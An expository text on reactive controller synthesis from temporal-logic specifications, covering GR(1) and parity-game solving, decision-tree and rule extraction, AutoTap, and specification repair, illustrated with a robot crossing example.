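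Both halves of the theorem are relative to the model and specification the engineer wrote. If the real robot sometimes needs two steps to leave B and the model does not allow for this, the theorem still holds for the model but does not cover the real robot.

### The cost of solving

Let N be the number of states. Each of the three layers can change at most N times before it stabilises, so a naive implementation may need on the order of N³ computations of CPre. Maderbacher and Bloem explain how to reduce this to N². When the outer sets shrink, the inner sets can only shrink too, so the algorithm can restart each X from its previous value instead of from the set of all states. For a million states, this lowers the worst case from 10¹⁸ computations to 10¹², ignoring a factor that depends on the numbers of goals and assumptions. Actual runs can need far fewer, as the crossing did.

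GR(1) synthesis is thus polynomial in the number of states but not in the length of the specification, because k Boolean variables can produce 2ᵏ states. Thirty variables can produce about a billion states.

Full LTL adds another exponential to the running time. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is hard for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth on all inputs. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. The bound applies to the hardest formulas of each length, and many practical ones are much easier.

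### Binary decision diagrams

Most GR(1) tools work on whole sets of states, because listing a billion states one by one would be slow even with a quadratic algorithm. Many tools store these sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A set of states can be treated as a function of the variables that returns yes for states in the set and no for all others. A BDD represents this function as a flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order, shares identical parts, and skips every test that cannot affect the answer.

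For example, the diagram for the set described by ¬(inB ∧ occ) first tests inB. If inB is false, the answer is yes. If inB is true, the diagram tests occ, and the answer is yes only if occ is false. These two tests are enough even if the specification contains a hundred further variables, although the set then has about 4 × 10³⁰ members.

The solver computes CPre on the diagrams themselves. The definition of CPre uses "and", "or" and "not", along with "for every" and "there is", which each eliminate a variable. The solver has a diagram operation for each of these. The time an operation takes depends on the size of the diagrams, not directly on the number of states.

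That size can depend heavily on the order of the tests. Suppose a robot and an obstacle each have a 20-bit position, and the solver needs the set of states in which the two positions are equal. If the diagram tests each robot bit next to the matching obstacle bit, it needs about 60 nodes. If it tests all the robot's bits first, it needs a separate node for every possible robot position, which means more than a million nodes. Tools search for good orders automatically, but some functions, such as the middle bit of a product of two numbers, have large diagrams in every order.

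### From LTL to parity games

Requirements that go beyond GR(1) lead to a more general game. The robot that must also recharge, for example, has three "if infinitely often, then infinitely often" requirements, one for recharging and one each for visiting A and C. A conjunction of such requirements, called pairs, is a Streett condition. Deciding who wins a Streett game is co-NP-complete, as Hausmann and colleagues recall, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely. The known bounds grow with the factorial of the number of pairs, which is only 6 for the three pairs in this example but about 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

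For an arbitrary LTL formula, a solver usually begins by building a deterministic automaton, a finite machine that reads the run and keeps the information needed to determine whether it satisfies the formula. The game then takes place on this automaton, and in many solvers it is a parity game. Each vertex of a parity game has a number called its priority. The players are called Even and Odd. In one common convention, Even wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and Odd wins otherwise.

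GR(1) fits this pattern with three priorities. The solver adds memory that cycles through the goals and, separately, through the assumptions. A vertex gets priority 0 if the controller has just completed a round of goals, 1 if the environment has just completed a round of assumptions, and 2 otherwise. If the goals recur, priority 0 occurs infinitely often and Even, who plays for the controller, wins. If the goals do not recur but the assumptions do, the lowest recurring priority is 1 and the controller loses. If neither recurs, the lowest recurring priority is 2 and the controller wins. The three layers of the GR(1) fixpoint correspond to these three priorities.

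Translating to parity can itself take a lot of computation. An automaton for LTL often comes with an Emerson-Lei condition, which combines several "infinitely often" events by "and", "or" and "not". To turn this condition into priorities, solvers commonly record the order in which the events last occurred, and c events have c! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten events. Hausmann and colleagues solve the Emerson-Lei game directly. Their bound contains the factorial of c once, instead of twice as in earlier bounds, and the strategies produced use as little memory as possible. However, their fastest algorithm treats vertices one at a time. A second version works on sets, so it could use decision diagrams, but it has a weaker bound.

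### How hard parity games are

The winner of a parity game needs no memory, only one fixed move for each vertex, and a table of these moves is quick to check. Since this holds for both players, deciding who wins is in both NP and co-NP, which is often a hint that a fast algorithm exists. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla asked for a polynomial-time algorithm in 1991. The first algorithms took exponential time, and subexponential ones followed in the early 2000s.

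*Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) made the next large step. It adds to the game a compact statistic of the play so far, which takes only polylogarithmic space. If the winner uses a memoryless strategy, this statistic correctly identifies the winner after finitely many steps, so the solver does not need to reason about infinite plays. The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically. When the number of priorities is small compared with the logarithm of the number of vertices, as in many synthesis problems, the running time of later versions is little more than the number of vertices times the number of edges.

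In November 2025, van der Heijden, in *Attractors Is All You Need*, presented an algorithm for a graph with n vertices and m edges that runs in time proportional to n²(n + m). The algorithm as printed gives a wrong answer on a game with five vertices:

| Vertex | Priority | Possible next vertices |
|---|---|---|
| v (Even chooses) | 3 | u, w |
| w | 4 | v |
| u | 2 | y |
| y | 1 | z |
| z | 5 | y |

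Odd wins from every vertex. If Even keeps moving between v and w, the lowest recurring priority is 3. If Even ever moves to u, the play ends up alternating between y and z, and the lowest recurring priority is 1. The algorithm still assigns v and w to Even. At the start it marks v as harmless because Even can move from there to u, which has a lower, even priority. It later discards u as lost but never removes the mark from v.

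A year later, a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games came from work on a more general kind of game. Hausmann and colleagues still used the quasi-polynomial bound in August 2026. By October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also listed quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, in which the players compete over the average of numbers on the edges, and stochastic games, which add chance moves. An unreleased OpenAI model produced all of these algorithms. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, then reported a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Parity games reduce in polynomial time to mean-payoff games, which reduce to stochastic games, so parity games can also be solved in polynomial time.

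This settles an old question in complexity theory, but LTL synthesis still takes a lot of computation in the worst case. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the game can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the 1989 lower bound still applies.

### Solvers in practice

Building the game is often the bottleneck, so successful LTL solvers try not to build all of it. Strix, developed at the Technical University of Munich, splits the formula into parts, translates these separately, and explores the resulting parity game from the initial state. It stops as soon as the explored part determines the winner. Strix dominated the LTL tracks of SYNTCOMP, the annual competition between synthesis tools, for several years with this approach.

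In 2024 another tool, SemML, won the competition's LTL realisability tracks. It also explores a parity game step by step, but uses machine learning to choose which part to explore next. A bad choice slows the solver down but cannot produce a wrong answer, because the solver still has to establish the winner on the part it has built.

Bounded synthesis searches for controllers in order of size. It uses a constraint solver to check whether any controller with one state meets the specification, then two, then three. This works well when a small controller exists, even if the full game would be very large. It is less suited to specifications that need large controllers. Proving that a specification is unrealisable requires a matching search for an environment strategy.

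Maderbacher and Bloem list several GR(1) implementations and case studies from a range of application domains. An engineer who can express a task in GR(1) usually has good reason to do so, because the solver can apply the fixpoint formula directly to the specification's variables without constructing an automaton.

### Unbounded data

So far every game has had finitely many states. If a robot's position can be any integer, the game has infinitely many, and the fixpoint computation may run forever. Suppose a robot on an endless line wants to reach position 0 and can move one cell per step. The attractor is {0} after the first round, {−1, 0, 1} after the second, and gains two positions in every further round. The robot can reach 0 from anywhere, but no finite number of rounds adds every position to the attractor.

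Decision diagrams over Boolean variables cannot store such sets, so solvers describe them with arithmetic formulas such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. If the formulas are linear, a solver can still eliminate the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" and decide whether two formulas describe the same set. Each CPre therefore remains computable, but the iteration may not terminate.

Maderbacher and Bloem study a case similar to the crossing, in which a robot shuttles along a track between a loading zone at x = min and an unloading zone at x = max. At each step the robot stays or moves one cell, and the wind then shifts it by −1, 0 or 1. The robot must never leave the track. A constant headwind would cancel every move, so the specification assumes that the wind blows from each side infinitely often. The engineer wants one controller that works for all values of min and max.

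Their method avoids computing a fixpoint for all tracks at once and proceeds in a loop:

1. It synthesises ordinary controllers for a few small values of min and max.
2. It compares these controllers and replaces the parts that differ with expressions in min and max, which gives one general program.
3. It constructs a candidate proof. This consists of an invariant, a condition that the program never leaves, and a ranking function, a measure of the remaining distance to the current goal.
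4. It checks the proof for all values. If the check fails for some pair of values, it adds that pair to the examples and starts again.

For the windy track, the resulting program stores the current target, as the crossing robot does. When heading to min with wind d, it moves left if x + d ≥ min + 1. Otherwise it makes no move of its own, so it cannot overshoot the end of the track. The program's size does not depend on the track's length, whereas a solver that treated each length separately would have to start again for each one.

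The loop can end with a verified program or with particular values for which no controller exists, or it can run forever. Maderbacher and Bloem prove that the general problem is undecidable, even when the problem for each fixed pair of values is decidable. The method is therefore not complete in the sense of the GR(1) theorem, but it is still sound because it returns a program only after the proof has passed the check. In their experiments, their prototype did much better on such families of problems than existing infinite-state tools.

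### Supervisory control

Control engineers developed a related theory, supervisory control, in the 1980s, starting with the work of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham. An automaton describes everything that a machine, called the plant, could do if left alone. Some of its events are controllable, such as starting a motor, and others are not, such as a breakdown or the arrival of a part. A supervisor watches the events and may disable controllable ones, but it does not choose the next event and cannot force one to happen.

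The usual requirements are that the plant never does anything forbidden and never reaches a state from which it can no longer complete its task. The second requirement is called non-blocking. The standard algorithm resembles the computation of the largest safe set. It removes states from which an uncontrollable event leads outside the set, then removes states from which no path leads to a completed task, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If any states remain, the result is the most permissive supervisor, which allows every behaviour that any correct supervisor would allow.

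At the crossing, people's arrivals are uncontrollable and the robot's moves are controllable. The most permissive supervisor forbids the robot from entering or staying in B when B will be occupied, and allows every other move in the table at the start of this section. Such a supervisor is useful when something else, such as a human driver or a separate planner, chooses among the safe moves.

Non-blocking is weaker than a liveness guarantee because it only requires that completion remain possible. The robot with the retreat rule is non-blocking, since at every moment it would reach C if people left B free for the next two steps. But people can keep the robot away from C forever, so the GR(1) specification rules this controller out.

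A GR(1) specification, however, usually has no most permissive solution. When B is free, a robot in A may cross at once or wait any finite number of steps and still visit C infinitely often. A controller that permitted every finite delay would also permit the robot to wait forever. The solver therefore has to return one of infinitely many correct controllers, and the theorem applies equally to those that cross at the first opportunity and those that wait much longer.

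## Turning the result into if-then rules

When the solver finishes with the crossing, it has a set of winning states and, for each goal, the rounds in which it added them. A robot could use this to look up its next move. In a larger problem, however, the lookup table can have millions of rows, too many for anyone to review. Engineers who want if-then rules can extract them from the solved game, or use methods that build rules directly from goals or properties without computing a full strategy.

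### From strategy to state machine

At the crossing, the rounds determine the robot's move once its current goal is known. The table has 20 entries because there are five safe states, two goals and two possible inputs at the next step.

The robot has to remember whether to visit A or C next, which takes one stored bit. Suppose it instead based each move only on its current cell, whether people occupy B now, and whether they will occupy it next. If people never entered B, the robot would observe the same thing on every visit there and always make the same move. It would never reach C if that move was to A, never get back to A if it was to C, and never leave B if it was to stay.

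A strategy with finite memory is a finite-state machine. Synthesis tools commonly use a Mealy machine, where δ(q, i) is the next machine state and λ(q, i) is the output, given the current machine state q and the new input i. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) gives 2 to the power O(n log n) as an upper bound on the number of machine states needed for a realisable specification described by an automaton with n states.

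The crossing needs far fewer than 20 entries. The robot starts in A with target C, and the target changes on each arrival. It is therefore only ever in A with target C, in C with target A, or in B with either target, which leaves six combinations of state and target. A standard procedure then merges the equivalent ones. It groups combinations that have the same outputs for all inputs, splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeats the splitting until nothing changes. A0 and A1 stay together because the robot's next move from A depends only on whether B will be free. The same goes for C0 and C1. Four machine states remain:

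| Machine state | If B will be free | If B will be occupied |
|---|---|---|
| At A, target C | enter B | stay in A |
| In B, target C | go to C | go to C |
| At C, target A | enter B | stay in C |
| In B, target A | go to A | go to A |

In two of these eight entries the robot stays where it is, and in the other six it moves one cell towards its target. The whole table therefore reduces to two rules, with the first taking priority:

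1. If B will be occupied and the robot is not in B, stay.
2. Otherwise, move one cell towards the target.

These are the two rules the engineer first wrote by hand, with the single added condition "and the robot is not in B".

Merging states is harder when some outputs are unspecified. The solver in *Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games* (2019) can leave an output unspecified when either value would work. Suppose the robot also has a lamp, and three machine states differ only in that the lamp is off in p, on in r, and unspecified in q. Then q can merge with p or with r, but the three cannot all merge, and the choice may affect which other merges are possible. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) notes that minimisation is efficient for fully specified machines but NP-complete for machines with unspecified outputs. It presents an exact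 method that uses a constraint solver and a faster method that may miss the minimum. For synthesis, a small enough machine is usually sufficient, even if it is not the smallest possible.

State machines are also a familiar format in robotics. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes supervisors synthesised for FlexBE, a tool for building robot behaviours.

### Decision trees

A machine with thousands of states needs a more compact form, such as a decision tree. Each inner node tests a condition, like "is the robot in B?", and each leaf gives an action. Every path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule. If the controller has memory, the stored value is one more variable to test.

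The usual learning algorithm starts at the root and chooses the test that best separates the actions. It measures how mixed a set of table entries is by its entropy,

H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of entries with action a. If all entries have the same action, H is 0. The gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two sets it produces, weighted by their sizes.

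The eight entries for the crossing contain six moves towards the target and two stays, so H is about 0.81. The test "will B be occupied?" splits them into a set of four moves, with entropy 0, and a set of two moves and two stays, with entropy 1. The average entropy is 0.5, so the gain is about 0.31. Testing which end is the target gains nothing, because each half still has three moves and one stay. The algorithm therefore starts with the occupancy test, then tests whether the robot is in B, which separates the remaining entries. The finished tree has two tests and three leaves and is equivalent to the two rules above.

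Finding the smallest possible tree is NP-complete, so tools rely on such step-by-step choices. These can get stuck, for example when the right action depends on whether two bits are equal, because testing either bit alone gives no information about which action to take. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues handle this in *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (2018) by looking two tests ahead when no single test helps.

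They also had to change the aim of the learning. Their algorithm continues until the tree reproduces every entry in the winning strategy, because one wrong move may let the environment win. In most machine learning, such an exact fit is a bad sign because part of the data is noise, but a winning strategy contains no noise.

Brázdil and colleagues compared these trees with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), choosing the smallest of 1,000 diagrams with random variable orders in each case. For 394 controllers that schedule the tanks of a washing system, the tree was always smaller, with about 24% as many inner nodes on average. For 976 games from random LTL formulas, the tree was smaller in 925 cases, equal in 3 and larger in 48. The trees are smaller partly because the formula behind a BDD fixes an answer even for situations that never occur, while the tree learner uses only the reachable entries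 and can leave out variables that make no difference to them.

For a system with two tanks, the trees for different filling delays differed only in two numbers, so a reader could work out the rule for any delay. In 12 further washing games, the environment could always win. Its strategy in the largest game took 554 nodes as a BDD and only five tests as a tree.

### Choosing among permitted actions

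The tree can shrink much more if the solver returns several permitted actions for each state, as it can for safety properties, because the tree then needs to contain only one of them. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a heating controller with 26,244 states for a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. A tree that kept all permitted actions needed 8,648 tests, and choosing one action per state beforehand reduced this to 2,703.

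Their own method makes the choice while it builds the tree. At each node it counts how often each action occurs, assigns every state its most frequent permitted action, picks a test, and recounts in both branches. This produced a tree with three tests. One heater is on when the second room is at 20.625 degrees or below, and the other follows the same rule for the fifth room, so the building needs thermometers in two rooms rather than ten. The tool also writes the tree as nested if-else statements in C, which engineers can load onto a small embedded device.

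*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) improved the choice of actions. It scores each test by how many actions the states on either side have in common. The sizes below count all nodes, including leaves, after the tools have reduced the permitted actions.

| Controller | States | Smallest BDD found | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 128 | 7 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 870 | 123 |
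| Cruise control | 295,615 | 1,448 | 3 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 18,186 | 31,499 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | none within 3 hours | 97 |

The truck controller shows that a small tree may not exist or may be hard to find. The cruise controller has a different problem. Its three-node tree only lets the car slow down until it reaches its minimum speed, which is safe but does nothing to keep a reasonable distance from the car ahead. A tree with all the safe options had 987 nodes with ordinary tests, but only 11 when an expert supplied tests based on the equations of motion.

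For goals beyond safety, removing permitted actions can break the guarantee. At the crossing, for example, the most permissive safe supervisor allows the robot to stay put except when it is in B and people are about to arrive. "Stay" is therefore the most frequent permitted action, and a tree that chooses it whenever it is permitted would leave the robot in A forever. Ashok and colleagues point out the same danger for a state with a permitted action that loops back to it. They avoid it by ensuring during synthesis that every permitted action makes progress. At the crossing, the solver could permit only moves that lead to an earlier round, plus waiting while people occupy B.

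If the model includes probabilities and the engineer can accept a small loss, the tree can shrink further. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller's value, such as its probability of reaching the goal, fall short of the optimum by at most ε. The tool removes states where the choice of action matters little or not at all, learns a tree from the rest, and cuts branches. A probabilistic model checker then confirms that the result is still within ε of the optimum.

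In one example, a robot on a hillside grid has to reach a repair site, and each move has a 10% chance of making it slide south. The older tool's tree had 33 nodes. Ignoring irrelevant states reduced it to 21, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduced it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. Across 38 benchmarks, the newer tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes in 15 cases with no loss and in 30 cases with a loss of 0.01. A tree for a game against an adversary cannot be shrunk this way, because the adversary could steer play into the states the tree ignores.

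### Behaviour trees

The rounds of a fixpoint also translate easily into a behaviour tree. For the goal inC, the root tries four branches in order and uses the first that applies:

1. If the robot is in C, report success.
2. If it is in B, go to C.
3. If B will be free, enter B.
4. Otherwise, wait.

This tree has nine nodes: the root, one for each of the two condition-action pairs, and one for each condition and action. The condition closest to the goal comes first, so the robot continues from the most advanced position it has reached. Shuttling requires a second tree for the goal inA and a stored target to choose between the two trees.

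In *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dong, Huang and Han (2026) use a similar idea for tasks with real-time limits. They combine the robot's workspace with clocks and the progress of the task, compute winning sets by nested fixpoints, and turn these sets into subtrees. A function that runs alongside the tree enforces the timing constraints. They prove that the result is correct for a fragment of signal temporal logic that includes safety, reaching a goal, responding to an event and recurring visits. They tested the method on a quadrotor with six specifications. *Designing Behavior Trees from Goal-Oriented LTLf Formulas* (2023) starts from LTLf, the logic for finite runs, and includes experiments with a Fetch robot.

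### Compiling goals into a circuit

Long before these tools, researchers wanted robots to react quickly without planning at every step. Kaelbling's 1988 paper *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* presented Gapps, a language in which the programmer writes a top-level goal and rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. A compiler turns the goal and rules into a circuit that produces an action within a fixed time.

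Gapps has three basic kinds of goal. The goal do(a) means performing action a now, ach(p) means making p true, and maint(p) means keeping p true once it is. The programmer uses a goal-reduction rule to specify that any action that leads to goal G′ also leads to goal G. For example, the programmer might reduce "be at the office" to "face the office" if the robot is facing the wrong way, and to "move forward" otherwise.

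The compiler applies these rules until it reaches concrete actions, and collects the results as condition-action pairs. For "G or H", it keeps the pairs for both goals. For "G and H", it combines each pair for G with each pair for H, requires both conditions to hold, and adds a check that the two actions are compatible. A robot can therefore talk and drive at once, because these actions use different outputs, but it cannot turn its left wheel at two speeds at once. The finished circuit outputs the action of the first pair whose condition is true.

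Combining separate programs for two goals may leave no action that suits both. Kaelbling's example is a robot that has to fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms. The program for the hammer sends it one way and the program for the saw sends it the other. The programmer has to add a special rule, such as fetching the closer tool first and holding on to it while fetching the other. Goals can also be ranked. For example, a robot may have to avoid crashes, move a block to another room and avoid bothering people, in that order of priority. If the robot would have to hit a wall to push the block out of a corner, it drops the last goal and asks a person to move the block.

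Kaelbling proved that the compiled program "weakly satisfies" the goal, provided the programmer's reduction rules are correct. This means that whenever one of its conditions is true, the corresponding action leads to the goal. The guarantee leaves two gaps:

- **No action.** The conditions need not cover every situation. If none of them holds, the circuit outputs an error signal. A program with no rules at all weakly satisfies every goal.
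- **No progress.** An action leads to ach(p) if it is consistent with p becoming true later. Kaelbling would have preferred to require actual progress but found no good way to define it for all domains.

At the crossing, waiting in A is always consistent with reaching C later, so a robot that waits there forever weakly satisfies the goal of reaching C. The rounds of the fixpoint add the missing measure of progress towards C, but the solver can compute them only because it has a model of the robot and the people.

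### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, made progress part of the definition. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules,

K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂, …, Kₘ → aₘ,

and the agent always performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true. K₁ is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. Actions can continue for any length of time. A robot with the action "move" keeps moving until a different rule becomes the first to apply.

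The programmer works backwards from the goal. In Nilsson's example, a robot has to grab a bar. The second rule makes the robot grab the bar if it is at the bar and facing it. The next rule moves the robot forward if it is on the bar's centre line, and the one after that drives it to the line if it is facing the line. The last rule applies in every other situation and makes the robot turn.

A program has the regression property if each action, continued while its condition holds, eventually makes a condition higher in the list true. It is complete if at least one condition is always true. Nilsson calls a program with both properties universal. Such a program always reaches its goal if sensing and execution are free of errors, because the agent keeps moving up a finite list. If something occasionally pushes the agent back down, or a lucky accident moves it further up, it continues from its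 new position.

The four branches of the behaviour tree for C form a teleo-reactive program. It is complete because the last rule always applies. The regression property requires that waiting eventually makes B free, so the program depends on the same assumption about people as the GR(1) specification. A teleo-reactive program has no separate place to state assumptions, so an engineer may miss this one.

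Nilsson expected people to write these programs by hand. He suggested that a planner could generate them by searching backwards from the goal, and reported early, unpublished work on this. A verifier with a model of the actions could check the regression property. But he left open how to combine reaching a goal with continuously avoiding something, and what it would mean to prove a program correct when some environments are so hostile that no agent could succeed.

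The robustness of teleo-reactive programs also makes them harder to debug. Nilsson found that a program with an error may still work rather well, because the robot recovers from the consequences. The error may cause trouble only later, when someone uses the program as part of a larger one.

### AutoTap

Trigger-action rules are a simple way for people without programming experience to automate their homes. A rule has the form "if an event occurs while some condition holds, take this action". *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute such rules from properties that the home must always satisfy.

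Suppose someone wants the window closed whenever it rains. A rule that closes the window when rain begins is not enough, because a person or another rule could open it while it is still raining. With AutoTap, the user instead states that "it is raining" and "the window is open" should never occur together. AutoTap translates this into LTL and computes the rules in three steps.

**1. Build an automaton of violating runs.** AutoTap models the devices as a system of states and events. Here the states record whether it is raining and whether the window is open, and the events are rain starting or stopping and the window opening or closing. AutoTap combines this model with an automaton for the negation of the property. The result is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. This one accepts exactly the runs of the home that violate the property.

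**2. Find the edges to cut.** A violation of a safety property can never be undone, so AutoTap can build the automaton with no edge from an accepting state back to a non-accepting one. Every violating run crosses from a non-accepting state to an accepting one, and AutoTap marks all the edges that make this crossing. The example has two such edges, one where rain starts while the window is open and one where the window opens while it is raining. Cutting both removes every violating run. Runs that satisfy the property never use these edges, so the user can still open the window in dry weather. Finding the edges takes time proportional to the number of edges in the automaton.

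**3. Write rules that cut them.** A rule cannot stop the rain from starting, but it can make the resulting bad state end at once. The event on the marked edge becomes the trigger, the state before it becomes the condition, and the action is an event that leads out of the bad state. AutoTap considers only actions that the devices can perform and that do not violate other properties. Where possible, it also avoids an action that merely reverses the trigger. Finally it simplifies the conditions and merges similar rules. For the window it produces two:

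- If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window.
- If the window opens while it is raining, close the window.

The second rule does reverse its trigger, but the only other way out of the bad state is for the rain to stop.

AutoTap ignores states that a rule ends immediately, so its guarantee is weaker than the formula. This does little harm when a window is open in the rain for a moment, but a robot at the crossing that drives into people and immediately backs out has already caused an accident. AutoTap's model also assumes that every action works and takes effect at once.

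The method works only for safety properties because it relies on violations being permanent. If a robot has to visit C infinitely often, no single step violates the requirement, so there is no edge to cut. This limit may matter little in a home. Zhang and colleagues asked 71 users of smart devices to describe properties they wanted, and nearly all the answers fitted seven templates, all of them safety properties. Some include time limits, such as requiring a door to lock within a certain time, and AutoTap handles these with countdown timers.

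### How AutoTap performed

In a second study, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 78 participants to write either trigger-action rules or AutoTap properties, and each participant worked on 7 of 14 tasks. On each of the 14 tasks, a larger share of the property group answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The gap was large when a task needed several rules. For example, stopping a robot vacuum from getting caught in the cord of open curtains takes two rules, one for the vacuum starting and one for the curtains opening. Under 5% of the rule group wrote both, while over 55% of the property group wrote the single property that was enough.

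The tasks somewhat favoured properties, because Zhang and colleagues based them on the properties from their first study. Participants gave the property interface a usability score of 63.2 out of 100, compared with 70.4 for the rule interface, but the difference was not significant.

The participants wrote 158 correct sets of properties, and AutoTap produced rules for 157. The remaining set required an oven door to be closed and locked whenever a certain person was in the kitchen. If that person walks in while the door is open, the system has to take two actions, closing the door and locking it, but AutoTap looks for only one action per edge.

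AutoTap can also repair existing rules. If one of the user's rules causes a violation, AutoTap splits that rule into separate cases and deletes only the harmful ones. Earlier repair tools could adjust the conditions of existing rules or add missing triggers, but could not write new rules. Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into correct programs, for example by deleting a rule or changing its action, and AutoTap fixed 23 of the 25 faulty versions. It failed on a thermostat rule that responded to temperatures above 80 degrees by setting the target to 81, which triggered the rule again. AutoTap treated each of these states as temporary and found nothing to repair.

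Later work also used people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. Trace2TAP (2020), by several of the same researchers, derives rules from logs of sensor readings and manual actions, and proposes changes when people undo a rule's action. Users no longer have to state a property, but without one the rules cannot be proved correct. The same applies when a language model proposes rules from a plain description.

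### Comparing the routes

The methods differ most clearly in how they treat a robot that parks in A forever. A GR(1) solver would not return this controller, because it does not visit C. The controller also fails Nilsson's regression test, since parking in A never makes a higher condition true. But it meets Kaelbling's definition of weak satisfaction, and AutoTap would accept it, because the robot never breaks a safety property. The same is true of the robot with the retreat rule.

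The solver's stronger guarantee requires a complete model and a search through the whole game, and the resulting strategy may be very large. Direct methods usually produce a rule set closer in size to what the user wrote. AutoTap's output grows with the number of ways to violate a property, and Gapps programs grow when the compiler combines the pairs for several goals. If two goals have ten pairs each, their conjunction can have a hundred.

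A tree extracted from a strategy keeps the strategy's guarantee as long as it reproduces every move. If a tool has removed or changed moves, the tree needs to be checked again, which Kinská and colleagues do automatically with their model checker.

### Are synthesised rules easier to understand?

Researchers often justify rules by their readability, but this justification is much weaker for synthesised rules in general than for the small examples. Most people could follow the two rules for the crossing or the heating tree with three tests. Larger synthesised controllers can have too many rules for anyone to read, whatever form the rules take. The truck controller's tree has 31,499 nodes, and the best tree that Ashok and colleagues obtained for a synthesised aircraft controller had more than 400,000 separate paths.

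The evidence also consists mostly of node counts. Kinská and colleagues call a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, but acknowledge that the complexity of the tests matters too. Even a short test can be obscure. If a tool numbers red, blue and green as 0, 1 and 2, a reader must know the numbering to see that "colour ≤ 1" means "red or blue". Ashok and colleagues therefore added tests that name the values directly. Stored memory causes a similar problem, because a solver typically produces numbered conditions such as "memory state is 17" rather than meaningful ones such as "target is C".

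AutoTap's study does not settle whether synthesised rules are as easy to understand as hand-written ones, because its participants wrote rules or properties and did not interpret rules that a tool had computed. The decision-tree experiments do not compare synthesised trees with programs that people wrote for the same task. A fair test would give engineers both kinds of program and measure how well the engineers predict each program's behaviour or find its errors.

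A rule can be easy to read even when it is hard to see why it works. A reader can tell at a glance that the crossing robot leaves B when people arrive. To check that it also keeps visiting both ends forever, the reader has to consider every pattern of arrivals, and the engineer got this part wrong when working by hand.

Reading the rules can reveal errors that the proof cannot. When Ashok and colleagues looked at a small tree for the cruise controller, they noticed that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away. The controller was correct for the model it came from, but the model did not describe the behaviour its designers had intended.

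## Faulty specifications and their repair

Someone discovered the cruise controller's odd behaviour by reading its rules, but algorithms can find some faults in a specification without that help. If no controller can meet the specification, the solver detects this and can compute an explanation. A fault is harder to notice when a controller exists but meets the specification by making an assumption fail instead of reaching the goal. The solver reports such a specification as realisable, so engineers need further checks.

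### Counter-strategies

Without the assumption that B is free infinitely often, the crossing specification is unrealisable, so the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller, called a counter-strategy. Here the counter-strategy is to have people occupy B at every step after the start, so that the robot can never safely leave A.

Georgescu and colleagues list three ways for a counter-strategy to succeed:

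- The environment meets its initial condition, and the controller breaks its own.
- The environment always obeys its step conditions, and the controller at some point breaks one.
- The environment meets all its recurring assumptions, and the controller misses a recurring goal.

A counter-strategy often has to react to what the controller does. For example, the slower robot has to stay in B for one more step after entering it. With the assumption about people restored, people can leave B free while the robot stays out and step onto it as soon as the robot has entered. The robot then either enters and shares B with people, or never enters and so never reaches C, even though people satisfy the assumption.

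The engineer can check whether real pedestrians would make these moves. If pedestrians would not step onto a crossing with a robot already on it, the engineer can add the step condition inB → ○¬occ for the environment, and the slower robot's specification becomes realisable. If they would, the engineer has to change the robot or the task. Some tools let the engineer choose the controller's moves and play against the counter-strategy, which helps when the counter-strategy is too large to read.

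### Unrealisable cores

A counter-strategy shows how the environment wins, but not which requirements let it win. An unrealisable core is a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together, although removing any one makes the rest achievable.

The simplest method deletes one guarantee at a time and runs the solver again. If the specification is still unrealisable, the guarantee stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. The crossing specification has seven conditions on the robot. Without the assumption about people, this method can drop the requirement to visit A and the movement rule for C, which leaves five:

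- The robot starts in A.
- At every later step it is in exactly one cell.
- From A it can only stay or enter B.
- It never shares B with people.
- It visits C infinitely often.

The conflict depends on all five. Without the rule about being in exactly one cell, for example, the controller could set both inA and inC to true.

A specification can have several cores, and the order of deletion determines which one the method finds. If the method first tries deleting the starting position, it can drop that condition and keep the requirement to visit A instead, because a robot that has to visit A gets stuck there on its first visit, wherever it started. Each attempted deletion requires solving another game, so tools for large specifications try to delete whole groups of guarantees at once.

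### Finding missing assumptions

A core narrows down the conflict, but the engineer still has to choose between adding an assumption and giving something up. Several assumptions would rule out people who occupy B forever:

| Assumption | What people may still do |
|---|---|
| □¬occ | never enter B |
| □(occ → ○¬occ) | occupy B for one step at a time |
| □◇¬occ | occupy B for any finite length of time |

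Each assumption in the table makes the specification realisable. One assumption is weaker than another if it permits every run the other does, and some more. The last assumption is the weakest, so under it the robot's guarantee covers more kinds of pedestrian behaviour than it does under the others.

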